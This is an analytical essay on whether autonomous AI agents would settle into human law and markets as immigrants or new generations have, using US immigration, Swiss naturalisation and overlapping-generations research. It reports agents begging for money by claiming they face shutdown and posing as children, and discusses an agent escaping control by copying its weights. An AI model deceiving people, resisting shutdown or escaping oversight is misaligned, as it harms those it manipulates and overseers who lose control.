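# AI agents as immigrants or a new generation: would they settle into human law and markets?

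## The two comparisons and what they are meant to show

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts on its own, for instance by buying, selling or writing software. Some writers expect such agents to enter human economies much as immigrants and each new generation have, by working, trading and owning property under existing laws. Other writers use the same comparison as a warning. The comparison is about whether agents would integrate, meaning pursue their aims through a society's existing law and markets rather than by force or outside them. Human newcomers have often done so, which makes the comparison appealing, but their reasons for integrating may not apply to software.

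### Agents, property and legal persons

Agents already do work that employers would otherwise pay people to do. In *Import AI 441*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark (2026) described an agent that downloaded the software it needed, built a search system and added a graphical interface while he wrote the essay. He planned to add "lieutenant" agents that would hand out tasks while he slept. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who would once have hired a small team but instead engages a team of AI agents, gives them their first instructions and leaves them to work without oversight. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) reported that agents were begging people for $20 and saying they would be shut down without it, sometimes while pretending to be children. Such messages are weak evidence that an agent wants anything, since a person could have set it up to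 beg.

No such agent can own the $20. A property right is a claim, enforceable in court, to hold a thing, use it, keep others from using it and pass it on. Only a legal person can have one, meaning anything that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, such as a human being or a company. AI agents do not currently qualify. When an agent does harm, courts look for its principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it acts. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the question of personhood arises only when there is no accountable principal, either because someone set the agent up to act for itself or because it has outlived or become separated from its owner.

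Legislatures could make AIs legal persons. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems are allowed to do this and none is required to, but advises all of them against it for now. Judges also seem unenthusiastic. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support for widening the category of legal persons.

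Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that markets rely on property, contract and agency law, which people built for people. In ancient Athens, their historical example, a man had to be a citizen to own land or enforce a contract in court. To be a citizen, he had to be registered in his father's village unit, and AI agents have no equivalent register.

### The shape of the argument

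Comparisons for AI are plentiful. *AI is Like…*, a survey of them, collects 55 and traces how the choice among them can steer policy. Many of them serve mainly to convey a picture. The immigrant comparison, in the hands of those who take comfort from it, is supposed to support a forecast, and it goes like this:

1. Human newcomers have mostly pursued their aims through the law and markets they found.
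2. AI agents will resemble human newcomers in the respects that led them to do so.
3. So AI agents will probably pursue their aims through existing law and markets too.

Historical evidence can largely settle the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Agents differ from immigrants in many ways, but a difference matters only if it bears on why immigrants settled in. If agents lack whatever caused immigrants to do so, the argument fails.

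The new-generation comparison has the same form as the immigrant one, but concerns how the young treat their elders. Each generation takes over the farms, firms and offices of the one before. It could outvote or overpower its elders once they are frail, but it mostly does not expropriate them, that is, take their houses and savings without consent or compensation. If AI agents take over from people in the same way, people could lose their lead in the economy and still keep what they own.

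### Hope: Hanson and Barnett

The economist Robin Hanson compared robots to immigrants in 2009, after asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like to have. Most wanted weak ones, lower in status than people. Hanson thought this was a mistake. He argued that we would want immigrants to our own country to be capable and law-abiding, because such people make the best trading partners, and that their values matter much less than a law both sides can accept. He added that immigrants who came in large numbers might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper, and that very unhappy ones might revolt. For a later period, when robots vastly outstrip people, he compared people to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have little work to sell and a strong interest in whether the locals respect property.

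Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) added the young to the comparison with foreigners. He considered the worry that only a fragile arrangement of culture, habits and institutions holds the present world together, and that AI might push it out of its safe range. He wrote that people have often had similar worries about admitting too many foreigners or letting the next generation question too many inherited traditions. He concluded that the worry is much more about big change in general than about AI.

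A year later, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in the magazine Quillette, Hanson argued that AIs are literally humanity's descendants. He defined a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and argued that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, people are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, markets and law, and AIs that help build later AIs will tend to pass these on. He concluded that treating AIs as invading aliens is an evolutionary mistake. He credits the phrase "mind children" to the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky.

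This argument is about whose side to take. It leaves open how the descendants will behave, and a descendant can still turn a parent out of the house. The new-generation comparison could reassure people now alive only if AI agents inherited the restraint that children show towards their elders, as well as laughter and markets.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and risks of AI, made the more detailed forecast in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts (Barnett, 2024). He doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He therefore expects an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, to press for legal rights instead. As a legal person, it could get a job, trade its labour for property and use the property to pursue its own goals. Scale and specialisation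 make trade worthwhile for both parties, so Barnett thinks people may well be better off even though these AIs do not share their goals.

His argument allows for AIs becoming smarter than people. He compares them to a population of genetically engineered humans, who would presumably come to surpass everyone else in intelligence and persuasion but who, he expects, would still largely work within existing institutions. He also compares AIs to a new generation, saying he would be as happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future as to give it to human children who do not share his exact values. The comparison with engineered humans is weaker support than it looks, because no such population has existed and we have only intuition about how it would behave. Engineered humans would also have human bodies and, presumably, a human upbringing, and much of the dispute is about whether agents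 can settle in without these.

In December of that year, Barnett turned the forecast into a proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024). He imagines agents of moderate power that still answer to people who can alter them or shut them down. Such an agent can try to escape by copying its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to computers beyond its owners' reach, or it can gain freedom by persuading people to give it rights. Only the second is integration. Barnett would make it the better option by letting agents own property, make contracts and bring legal claims, an idea that Salib and Goldstein (2026) worked out in the Virginia Law Review. His forecast therefore depends on AI agents first winning legal personhood from people who may well refuse. The comparison with immigrants tends to hide this condition, because a human immigrant today is ordinarily a legal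 person on arrival.

### Warning: Harari and Grace

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the comparison for the opposite purpose in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that every country would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants are millions of AIs that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He granted that they would bring benefits, including AI doctors, AI teachers and even AI border guards to stop illegal human immigrants. He then turned to the usual complaints that immigrants take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. He was not sure that these are true of all human immigrants, but he was certain that they would be true of AI immigrants. He said AIs would take many jobs, change religion and even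 romance, and probably be loyal to some company or government abroad, most likely in China or the United States.

Harari then asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AI immigrants as legal persons. The law already recognises companies, as well as some rivers in New Zealand and gods in India, but human executives or trustees make the decisions for them. Harari expected that AIs would soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a corporation with no human behind them. A country that refused to recognise them would still face the issue, because another country might recognise millions of AIs, whose corporations would then want to do business across the border. He also feared that the newcomers might take over, as Anglo-Saxon mercenaries once did in Britain.

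Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, wrote the most compact version. Advanced AI, in the words of Grace (2026), in *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, is "basically the embodiment of immigration as envisioned in the conservative nightmare". She lists six features:

- A society lets in a large number of new agents.
- They do not clearly share its values, and the locals suspect that a society full of them would be awful.
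- The locals expect very cheap labour from them.
- That labour undercuts wages and leaves locals unemployed.
- Over time the newcomers gain power in the economy, politics and culture, and end up sidelining the original population, including the people who first profited from the cheap labour.
- Meanwhile half the locals may befriend them and try to hand all this over.

Grace takes no position on whether the description fits human immigrants, but she thinks it fits the AI that is likely to come, and that such AI would be worse than the nightmare in several ways. Foreigners presumably share a great deal with the locals as humans, while AIs may have radically alien values. If AIs are not conscious, their "lives" are probably worth nothing. Their labour would be cheaper than any before it and probably more competent, and the influx would be enormous.

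By September 2026 the comparison had reached party politics. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* reports that Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, used the phrase ‘algorithmic immigrants’ five times at a debate in Dallas while arguing against AI and the data centres that run it.

Harari and Grace can make their case while accepting that human immigrants mostly settled in, and neither commits to a bleak view of immigration. They dispute the second premise, that AI agents resemble those immigrants.

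Barnett and Grace also differ over what would count as things going well. Barnett mainly argues that unaligned AIs will not seize power by force. No step on Grace's list involves force, and each could happen through lawful hiring, lawful trade and open politics. Both could turn out to be right if AI agents keep the law but people still end up with little work and little say. Evidence that agents would integrate therefore does not by itself show that people would be glad of it.

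### Immigrants, children and software

Hanson and Barnett switch freely between comparing AI agents to immigrants and to children, but the two comparisons rest on different facts. An immigrant typically arrives as an adult raised in another society. The host country had no part in that upbringing, but it can choose whom to admit, and it gets a worker at once. A child arrives helpless and spends about two decades learning language, manners and law from the people it will replace. So the immigrant comparison, if it holds, should reassure even someone who expects AI agents to have strange values, because people with foreign upbringings have found it in their interest to trade and obey the law. The new-generation comparison is reassuring only to the extent that training does for an AI what upbringing does for a child. The comparisons also differ in timing, since immigrants live alongside the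 natives, while children take over as their elders retire and die.

AI agents only partly fit either comparison. Like adult immigrants, they are ready to work on their first day, but like a new generation, they are formed from the society they enter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes Claude as having emerged mainly from a vast amount of human experience. It sees some likeness between shaping Claude and raising a child, but it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out. Claude can also lack lasting memory and run as many instances at the same time. Unlike an immigrant or a child, an agent has a maker that can change what it wants and hire out many copies of it. That much control could make agents easier to live with than any human newcomer if the makers use it well, but a mistake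 in training would give every copy the same fault.

Most agents today work for somebody, as Clark's agent did when it built what he wanted. The comparisons apply only to agents that have purposes of their own, as immigrants and grown children do. Clark expects that agents around him will soon work "increasingly of their own free will".

### Four conditions

The most likely reasons human newcomers settled in are four features of their situation, each of which may not apply to AI agents.

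Human immigrants and new generations shared values with the people they joined, at least the broad ones common to humans. Replying to Barnett's December 2024 post, Steven Byrnes argued that almost everyone is intensely motivated to fit into the surrounding culture, that the economy depends on this more than Barnett thinks, and that we should not expect powerful AIs to have that motivation. Hanson would answer that shared law can do most of what shared values do.

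Immigrants and locals also depended on each other, because employers wanted workers and immigrants wanted wages. Generations depend on each other too, since the young need raising and the old need care. Barnett's forecast relies on trade, which continues only while people have something the agents want. Byrnes calls the period in which humans still do economically relevant work temporary, and Hanson largely concedes this when he pictures humanity in retirement.

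Comparable power is a further condition, as Barnett's best example shows. He imagines an AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities are roughly human, theft and fraud are poor strategies because they risk getting it shut down, and it does better to buy or make paperclips lawfully. This reasoning is sound at that level of ability, but it doesn't show that an AI would obey the law if it could expect to get away with theft or fraud. Hanson would reply that rival AIs will hold each other in check, as armies do.

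Finally, Grace's *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026) points out that until now human procreation was the only way to make new agents of any strategic importance, so their number in the world could not jump, although migration sometimes made it jump in one place. AI agents can start up whenever someone has a use for them. This matters for the exception Hanson made in 2009 for immigrants who could vote down the law that protects the natives. If AI agents had votes, their population might grow large enough to do so between one election and the next.

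## How immigrants and their children have joined existing economies

Human newcomers have mostly worked within existing law and markets, as the first premise of the immigrant argument requires. But poor immigrants have generally not caught up with natives within a generation, contrary to the popular story. The longest record comes from the United States, which has had very large immigration and a census that lists people by name.

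### Earnings

Between 1850 and 1913 the United States kept its border open to Europeans, and almost 30 million came. By 1910 immigrants made up 22 percent of the labour force. A commission that Congress set up in 1907 concluded that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe would be unable to assimilate. Later economists thought this far too pessimistic, because in their data immigrants started in worse-paid jobs than natives and caught up after ten to twenty years.

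Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson (2014), in *A Nation of Immigrants*, showed that much of this catching up was an illusion. Earlier studies had mostly compared immigrants who had been in the country for different lengths of time. If, in 1920, a man who arrived in 1895 earned $100, as natives did, and a man who arrived in 1915 earned $50, then 25 years in America would seem to close the gap. But the first man might be a literate German craftsman and the second an unskilled Italian labourer who would never earn as much. Also, more than a quarter of the immigrants went back to Europe. If those who did badly were more likely to leave, those still there after twenty years would look successful even if nobody's job had improved.

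The study avoided both problems by using name, age and birthplace to trace 21,000 men, both natives and immigrants from 16 countries, through the censuses of 1900, 1910 and 1920. The censuses did not record wages, so the study assigned each man the typical earnings of his occupation, in 2010 dollars. In the older kind of comparison, new arrivals held jobs that paid about $1,200 a year less than natives' jobs, and the gap vanished over thirty years. Among the men traced through the censuses, the average immigrant started in a job that paid the same as natives' jobs or slightly more, and then moved up at the same rate. Immigrants who went home had typically held jobs paying 12 percent less than the jobs of those who stayed.

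Outcomes differed widely by country of origin. Long-term immigrants from poorer countries started about $1,700 behind natives and typically closed only 40 percent of that gap in thirty years, leaving aside the Finns, who fell further behind. Those from richer countries started about $800 ahead and pulled slightly further away. Such differences carried over into the second generation. All these figures use typical pay by occupation, so they cannot show whether an immigrant carpenter earned less than a native one. They also use pay from 1950. With pay from 1901, even the men who stayed started behind and never quite caught up, though much of the apparent catching up is still an illusion.

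This doesn't weaken the premise, because immigrants can join an economy without catching up with anyone. They took jobs and advanced at the same pace as natives. But many of those who did not succeed in America left. AI agents have no home country to return to, so their makers would have to withdraw the ones that failed. Anyone who then judged agents by those still in service would repeat the mistake economists made when they judged immigrants by those who stayed.

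### The second generation

*Intergenerational Mobility of Immigrants in the US over Two Centuries* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2019) compared millions of fathers and sons over more than a hundred years. It found that the sons of immigrants from nearly every country of origin rose further economically than the sons of US-born men. Their advantage is about as large today as it was a century ago, although the countries immigrants come from and American immigration policy have changed greatly.

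This can be true despite the lasting gaps between groups. A poor immigrant's son might climb further than the son of an equally poor native and still end up below the native average, because he started so far below it.

One reason is that immigrant families moved to places where children had better prospects. Another, at least in the past, is what the researchers call "under-placement": the fathers ranked lower in income than their abilities would suggest, as a trained man who speaks no English might, so their sons could more easily move up. Schooling mattered too. Working Immigrants' *Immigrants have been upwardly mobile for a long time* (2021) quotes the researchers' finding that, when fathers had equally little education, immigrants' children tended to complete more years of school than natives' children.

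### Crime

The premise is also about obeying the law, and the longest data series on that tracks imprisonment. *Law-Abiding Immigrants* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2024) uses the census, which includes prisoners, to compare immigrant and US-born men aged 18 to 40 from 1870 to 2020. Immigrants were about as likely as the US-born to be in prison in 1870 and slightly less likely from 1880 to 1950. The gap had widened by 1960, when about 300 of every 100,000 immigrant men were in prison, compared with about 900 of every 100,000 US-born men. Today immigrant men are 60 percent less likely to be in prison than US-born men, and 30 percent less likely than white US-born men.

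An earlier version of *Law-Abiding Immigrants*, which goes back to 1850, shows that immigrants were in prison more often than white US-born men before 1870. Men from Mexico and Central America had high incarceration rates until 1960. Since 2005 they have again been incarcerated more often than white US-born men, though much of the increase comes from federal immigration detention, often for immigration offences.

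Neither the threat of deportation nor the removal of offenders fits the evidence as an explanation for the relative decline in immigrants' imprisonment. The decline also appears among immigrants who have become citizens, whom the government cannot deport, and it began in the 1960s, long before deportations rose sharply around 2000. Changes in immigrants' age, origin or education do not explain it either. If anything, given their schooling, one would expect more of them to be imprisoned.

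Abramitzky and colleagues suspect that changes among the US-born are part of the explanation. Over the same decades, US-born men with little education dropped out of work and married less, while immigrants, who mostly did manual and service jobs, may have escaped the worst of the economic change. People who migrate are also more adaptable, more willing to move and more enterprising than those who stay at home. Nobody has shown how much each of these factors matters. The last one complicates the comparison with AI, because agents are selected by their makers, whereas migrants select themselves.

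Incarceration rates are an imperfect measure of crime, since many crimes go unreported and many offenders go free. The American pattern also does not hold everywhere. A number of studies, mostly from Europe, find that recent waves of immigrants raised local crime rates, while others, including American ones, find no effect. The effect seems to depend on who immigrates and where they settle.

### Institutions

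Newcomers can obey the law and still vote to change it, which was the exception Hanson made in 2009. Immigration to Israel is close to an experiment on this. Israel's Law of Return lets Jews from anywhere immigrate. When the Soviet Union relaxed its limits on leaving, and then collapsed, so many people came from there that Israel's population grew by 20 percent in the 1990s.

In *Does mass immigration destroy institutions?*, Powell, Clark and Nowrasteh (2017) examined whether these arrivals from a communist state had damaged Israel's economic institutions, such as secure property and open trade. They used synthetic control, a method that combines data from several other countries into an artificial Israel that closely tracks the real one up to the influx, then compares the two afterward. The real Israel's economic institutions improved substantially over the decade, probably by more than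 they would have without the immigrants, while the researchers found no change in its political institutions. They attributed the economic improvement mainly to the immigrants' own participation in politics.

Earlier work by the economist J.R. Clark and several co-authors had pointed in the same direction. It compared countries with different levels of immigration and found little sign of harm to institutions. But as the Cato Institute notes, the data came from a world of restricted migration. Powell, writing in the magazine Reason, grants that such studies might miss the effects of an open border, because governments had controlled how many migrants came and what kind. Israel and Jordan each let in a far larger wave. Refugees from the First Gulf War arrived in Jordan in 1990 and 1991 in numbers equal to 10 percent of its population. *How Mass Immigration Affects Countries with Weak Economic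 Institutions* applies the same method to Jordan and finds a lasting improvement in its institutions.

A synthetic control cannot separate the effects of immigration from those of anything else that happened only in Israel during those years. In a debate at Cato Unbound, Peter Skerry objected that two large but discrete waves in the Middle East are very different from the steady flow, legal and illegal, that the United States has had since 1965. Israel also admitted people whom it already regarded as its own. Its experience is good evidence that a society can take in a great many newcomers at once, but much weaker evidence about newcomers who are unfamiliar to it, as AI agents may well be, in addition to being numerous.

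The economist Garett Jones argues the opposite in *The Culture Transplant*. He says immigrants bring norms, such as how far to trust strangers and what to expect of government, and pass them on to their descendants, so that over generations the new country becomes more like the ones they left. The evidence from Israel covers a single decade, which is too short to refute a claim about generations.

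Evidence on culture over longer periods gives Jones some support, but not enough to establish his argument. Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson, in *Cultural Assimilation During the Age of Mass Migration*, used two million census records to study the names immigrants gave their children. The longer the parents had been in America, the less foreign the names they chose, and they eventually closed half the gap with natives. Immigrants from more distant cultures changed faster. Names, however, are easier to change than trust. In Europe, survey evidence in *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* shows immigrants' values also moving towards those of natives. Immigrants' norms therefore persist in part, but they also move towards the host country's. Jones is right about the danger only if the part that persists is enough to damage institutions, and in Israel and Jordan it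 did no visible damage in the short run.

The European survey also bears on Hanson's view that shared law matters more than shared values. It found that how close immigrants' values were to natives' only weakly predicted how well the immigrants did at work, socially and in politics. A critic can accept this evidence and still worry about the pace of immigration. In the Cato Unbound debate, Eric Kaufmann raised that worry and proposed limiting immigration to the rate at which a society can assimilate it.

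### What citizenship changes

Barnett expects that legal rights would lead AI agents to live lawfully. Immigrants with more rights are often better integrated, but that could be because countries give rights to those who have already settled in. Swiss politicians disagree about whether citizenship helps immigrants integrate or should be a reward for those who have finished integrating. Those who see it as a reward argue that granting it early removes the reason to integrate.

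Until 2003 some Swiss municipalities decided citizenship applications by secret ballot. Each voter received a leaflet describing the applicant's origin, job, education, family and language skills, and voted yes or no. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono (2016), in *Catalyst or Crown*, collected the results for 2,225 applicants in 46 municipalities and later interviewed 768 of them. By then the average new citizen had held a Swiss passport for about 15 years.

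An applicant who gets 51 percent of the vote is much like one who gets 49 percent, because the weather or something else on the ballot that day could have tipped the result. So if narrow winners and narrow losers later lead different lives, the vote is probably the cause. The study scored people on a scale built from four questions: whether they planned to stay in Switzerland, whether they felt discriminated against, whether they belonged to a local club, and whether they read Swiss newspapers or ones from their home country.

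Narrow winners scored about 0.14 higher. This understates the effect of citizenship because many losers applied again and succeeded, so a narrow win raised the chance of ever becoming a citizen by only about 28 percentage points. For people whose citizenship depended on that first vote, the effect is therefore about 0.14 divided by 0.28, or 0.5, which is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). A second method, which compares applicants who looked alike on the leaflets, gives almost the same estimate. It also shows that new citizens were 28 percentage points less likely to feel discriminated against. They were much more likely to plan on staying for good, but their gain in club membership was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

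Most of the benefit went to the groups the Swiss treated worst. The gain was 0.52 for people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia and 0.06 for everyone else. In those marginalised groups, low-skilled and better-skilled applicants gained about equally, which the researchers took as a hint that citizenship worked mainly by changing how natives treated them. Resentment among rejected applicants does not seem to explain the result, since they trusted the courts and local authorities as much as successful applicants did. GLOBALCIT's *Naturalization fosters the long-term political integration of immigrants* reports that the same team also found gains in political knowledge and participation.

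The design is good at showing cause and effect, but only for the people studied, all of whom had applied for citizenship and lived in the country long enough to qualify. Those who lost the vote kept their permanent residence, and with it the right to stay, choose an employer and draw benefits, so the study compares full membership with a status not far short of it. An AI agent that can own nothing today would be taking a much bigger step, and there are no close votes from which to estimate its effect. The study also did not measure crime.

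The evidence that rights help immigrants is weaker for earnings. *The economic returns to citizenship* (Hainmueller and Laitin, 2026) pooled 31 studies and found that immigrants who became citizens earned 9.9 percent more on average. The estimate from the Swiss votes was similar, at 11.3 percent. But in New York, where a lottery gave some immigrants vouchers for the application fee, citizenship raised earnings by an estimated 1.9 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero. The lottery winners showed no measurable gain in wider integration either, although citizenship made them less afraid of deportation.

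The New York trial also shows how the higher figures can arise. Among immigrants there who received no voucher, those who became citizens anyway earned 9.6 percent more four years after the lottery. People apparently tend to naturalise when their careers are starting to do well. There has been only one such lottery and one study of earnings after close votes, so the true effect may well differ from country to country. Still, if a government gave legal rights to the best-behaved AI agents and then saw that agents with rights behaved well, it would learn very little about whether the rights had improved their behaviour.

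### What did the work

Five mechanisms recur in this record, and they depend to different degrees on having a body, a childhood and a single life. Having a single life means that nobody can copy or restart the individual, and that the same individual lives on to bear the results of what it does now.

| Mechanism | Body | Childhood | Single life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | No | Yes | No |
| Intermarriage | Yes | Yes, for its effect on children | Yes |
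| Local reputation | No | No | Yes |
| Prospect of citizenship | No | No | Yes |
| Employment | Not for software work | No | No |

Schooling mostly affected the second generation. In the early twentieth century, American reformers championed compulsory schooling and child labour laws partly to help absorb immigrants, whose children often left school young to work in the mills. Training is the closest equivalent for an AI, but a company decides what the AI is taught, whereas a public school is accountable to the society the child is joining and teaches the child alongside natives' children.

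Many immigrants married natives. These marriages give newcomers relatives who know the language and hear about jobs, and children who belong to both groups. AI agents have no close substitute for marrying into a community.

Local reputation can outweigh long residence and fluency in the language. *Integration gaps persist* describes the case of Nancy Holten, who moved from the Netherlands to Switzerland as a child, lived there for thirty years, spoke fluent Swiss German and raised two children. She also campaigned against cowbells, hunting and piglet racing. Her municipality, where residents vote on citizenship applications, rejected hers twice on the grounds that she had not integrated. A foreign name can also be a lasting disadvantage. Abramitzky and colleagues compared brothers from the same household and found that those with more foreign names completed fewer years of school, had higher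 unemployment and earned less, though their parents may also have treated them differently. A person with a bad reputation in a small town has to rebuild it or move away, whereas an AI agent's operator could restart the agent under a new name the same day, unless someone kept a register that prevented this.

The prospect of citizenship is valuable only to someone who expects to be around to enjoy it. A century ago, two people who worked on the American commission's report wrote that immigrants who meant to stay began adapting to their new life at once, while those who meant to go home had little use for English and saved their money to invest there. *Naturalisation and Immigrant Earnings* (Peters, Schmeets and Vink, 2019) argues from Dutch evidence that immigrants invest in their skills before they become citizens because they expect it to pay off afterwards. The Swiss votes cannot measure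 this effect, because Switzerland required twelve years of residence, and both successful and rejected applicants had already worked towards citizenship. An AI agent whose maker will replace it next year has no reason to work towards something that takes twelve years to earn, unless it cares what its successors get.

Agents come closest to matching immigrants in employment. Of the immigrants who held unskilled jobs in 1900, 32 percent had skilled or semi-skilled manual work by 1920, compared with 24 percent of natives who also started in unskilled jobs. Natives more often became farmers, some of them probably by inheriting the farm. Software can move into more skilled work without a body or a childhood, and is already doing so. But a job also gave immigrants something to lose, because they had to pay for food and rent, even in old age. An agent's maker usually pays for its electricity and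 computing, so a wage would discipline the agent only if it could keep the money and wanted something that money buys.

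## Why the young leave the old their property, and whether later AIs would

Working people in a rich country leave retired people their property and also pay taxes towards their pensions. They do this even though workers outnumber retirees, staff the police and the banks, and make nearly everything that a pension buys. *Social Security Survival*, a 1983 paper on the American state pension, asked why the young did not oppose the system more, when their contributions might well have earned significantly more in private retirement schemes.

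The young leave the old their property partly out of family feeling and partly because old people vote. Economists have another explanation that depends on neither, so it might also apply to AI agents, if they grow old in some sense.

### Support from people not yet born

Paul Samuelson posed the problem in 1958. In the simplest version of his model, people work in the first half of their lives and are retired in the second, so each generation of workers overlaps with the retired generation before it. All goods spoil, so nobody can store them for old age. Workers would give up some of what they make now in return for support later, but they have nobody to make this trade with. The people now retired will be dead by the time repayment is due, and the people who could repay the workers are not yet born.

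An economy of overlapping generations can leave people worse off than they need be even if its markets are perfectly competitive (Weil 2008, *Overlapping Generations*). According to Banyár (2014), in *A modern nyugdíjrendszer kialakulásának két története*, Samuelson concluded that the generations need a social contract of the kind Hobbes and Rousseau described, with social security as its modern form. But somebody has to enforce a contract, and the old are in no position to do so.

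Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, worked out how the generations could enforce it themselves. In his Pension Game, players stand in a line and each moves once, choosing whether to support the player before them. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, gave the outcomes these values:

| A player who... | and gets support from the next player | and gets none |
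|---|---|---|
| supports the player before | 50 | 15 |
| gives no support | 70 | 30 |

If players cannot influence the next player's choice, they do better to give nothing, since they get 70 instead of 50 if the next player gives support, and 30 instead of 15 if not. Everyone then gets 30. But suppose each player gives support if all earlier players did, and otherwise gives nothing. Now a player who gives support gets 50 and a player who doesn't gets 30, so even a wholly selfish player supports the old.

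Leaving old people their property works in much the same way. Unlike Samuelson's retirees, who own nothing, real ones own houses and shares. But shares provide an income only while people at work keep paying the dividends. A young generation therefore supports the old by respecting their shares, and if it seizes them, it makes the choice in the bottom row of the table.

Hammond's players each move once. Kandori (1992) proved in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* that players who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain almost any arrangement that benefits them all, provided that they live and overlap for long enough. Young players who cheat would then lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of their lives. For AI agents, the number of dealings probably matters more than the number of years. Even if a maker replaces a model after a year, the model could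 deal with its successor millions of times, but only if the maker keeps both running.

### What happens if one generation is the last

The rule relies on there always being a next player. If everybody knows that the tenth player is the last, nobody can reward or punish that player, who therefore gives nothing. The ninth player foresees this, expects no support whatever happens, and gives nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier player. In theory, if everyone knew that some generation would be the last, the rule would fail today, even if that generation were centuries away.

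An uncertain end weakens the rule of giving support much less than a certain one does. With the payoffs above, a player who gives support gets 50 if the next player does the same, and 15 if the next player gives nothing or never arrives. A player who gives nothing can count on 30. If *q* is the chance that the next player arrives and keeps the rule, giving support is the better choice when 50*q* + 15(1 − *q*) is more than 30, which is true when *q* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Human generations can easily be that confident, because nearly all young people expect to grow old and expect younger people to be there when they do.

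The rule also requires players to know what happened before they arrived. Someone who refuses to support a cheat is following the rule, but a newcomer who sees only the latest move cannot tell this from cheating. *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon, 2001) showed that in some games cooperation is impossible if newcomers can see only recent history. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) found that even mild gaps in what people know about the past make support for the old fragile. This should be less of a problem for AI agents, which could keep excellent records and would almost certainly know if an earlier generation had seized everything people owned.

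Even with full information, players may not find the rule. Offerman and colleagues had 77 people at Tilburg University play Hammond's game for money. After each choice there was a 90 percent chance that the line would continue, so nobody knew who would be last. Only 16 percent of choices supported the previous player. This rose to 37 percent in other sessions, where the researchers passed on an earlier participant's advice to follow the rule, with an explanation of why it would pay. Even then, players who gave support earned less on average than those who gave none, 36 guilders compared with 42.50.

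Each participant also wrote down a full strategy, and 42 percent of those who had received the advice wrote that they would never give support. When Offerman and colleagues simulated long lines of these strategies, support began at 37 percent and soon fell to 7 percent, lower than in the sessions without advice. The first selfish player set off the punishment, and the players who followed the rule kept it going.

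Students in a laboratory have no courts or customs to help them predict what others will do, so their behavior is not a forecast about pensions. But it is a good reason not to assume that agents will follow a rule just because they would all gain if everyone did. Real societies use institutions to support the rule. Kotlikoff, Persson and Svensson (1988) suggested in *Social Contracts as Assets* that the old in effect sell the social contract to the young, who pay for it by supporting them. A generation that broke the contract would have nothing to sell when it grew old.

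### People as the retired generation

In 2009, Hanson pictured humanity in retirement while machines do the work, which would put people permanently in the position of Samuelson's old. He was optimistic about this, provided that the machines kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. He thought the world would be so rich that people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, if not central, place from which to watch.

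A young worker who votes to take pensioners' houses puts her own future at risk, because she will one day be a pensioner, but no machine will ever be an elderly human. Under the overlapping-generations explanation, machines would have a reason to leave people their property only if they expected to be treated later as they treat us. Hanson's condition of a shared law would achieve this, but he did not explain why machines would keep to that law once they could write one for themselves alone.

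### Assadi's answer

Guive Assadi tries to give the reason in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI labs. He wants AIs to have property rights so that they will have something to lose if the property system breaks down. Salib and Goldstein's similar proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, but Assadi's allows for people who do no useful work and live off what they own.

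In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi told the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, that the rights would go to AIs whose goals persist from one situation to the next. He thought the models of early 2026 did not yet have such goals. Under his proposal, AIs that did could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares or bonds. People could no longer own these AIs, but they could still own land, data centres and the companies that make AIs.

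Assadi's central claim is that secure property is a focal point, a rule that people follow because each expects the others to follow it, just as drivers keep to one side of the road. An owner who sees others lose their property has two reasons to worry. He may be next, and even if he isn't, he will have less to buy, because people work and invest less when they might lose the proceeds. Neither reason requires him to like the victims, share their values, trade with them or fear them. Assadi adds that respect for property is not an innate human value that AIs would have to inherit. Hunter-gatherer bands have commonly made skilled hunters share their kills, and have ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered those who refused.

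Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal land is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win any war that followed. Assadi grants that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that seizing everything Alaskans own would destroy everyone's trust in property.

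The example is weaker evidence than it seems because the temptation is so small. Shared among all other Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each, and few people would put their house at risk for that. It is a fair comparison for a distant future in which AIs own nearly everything and people's share is negligible, but not for the period before that, when people would still own most of the world.

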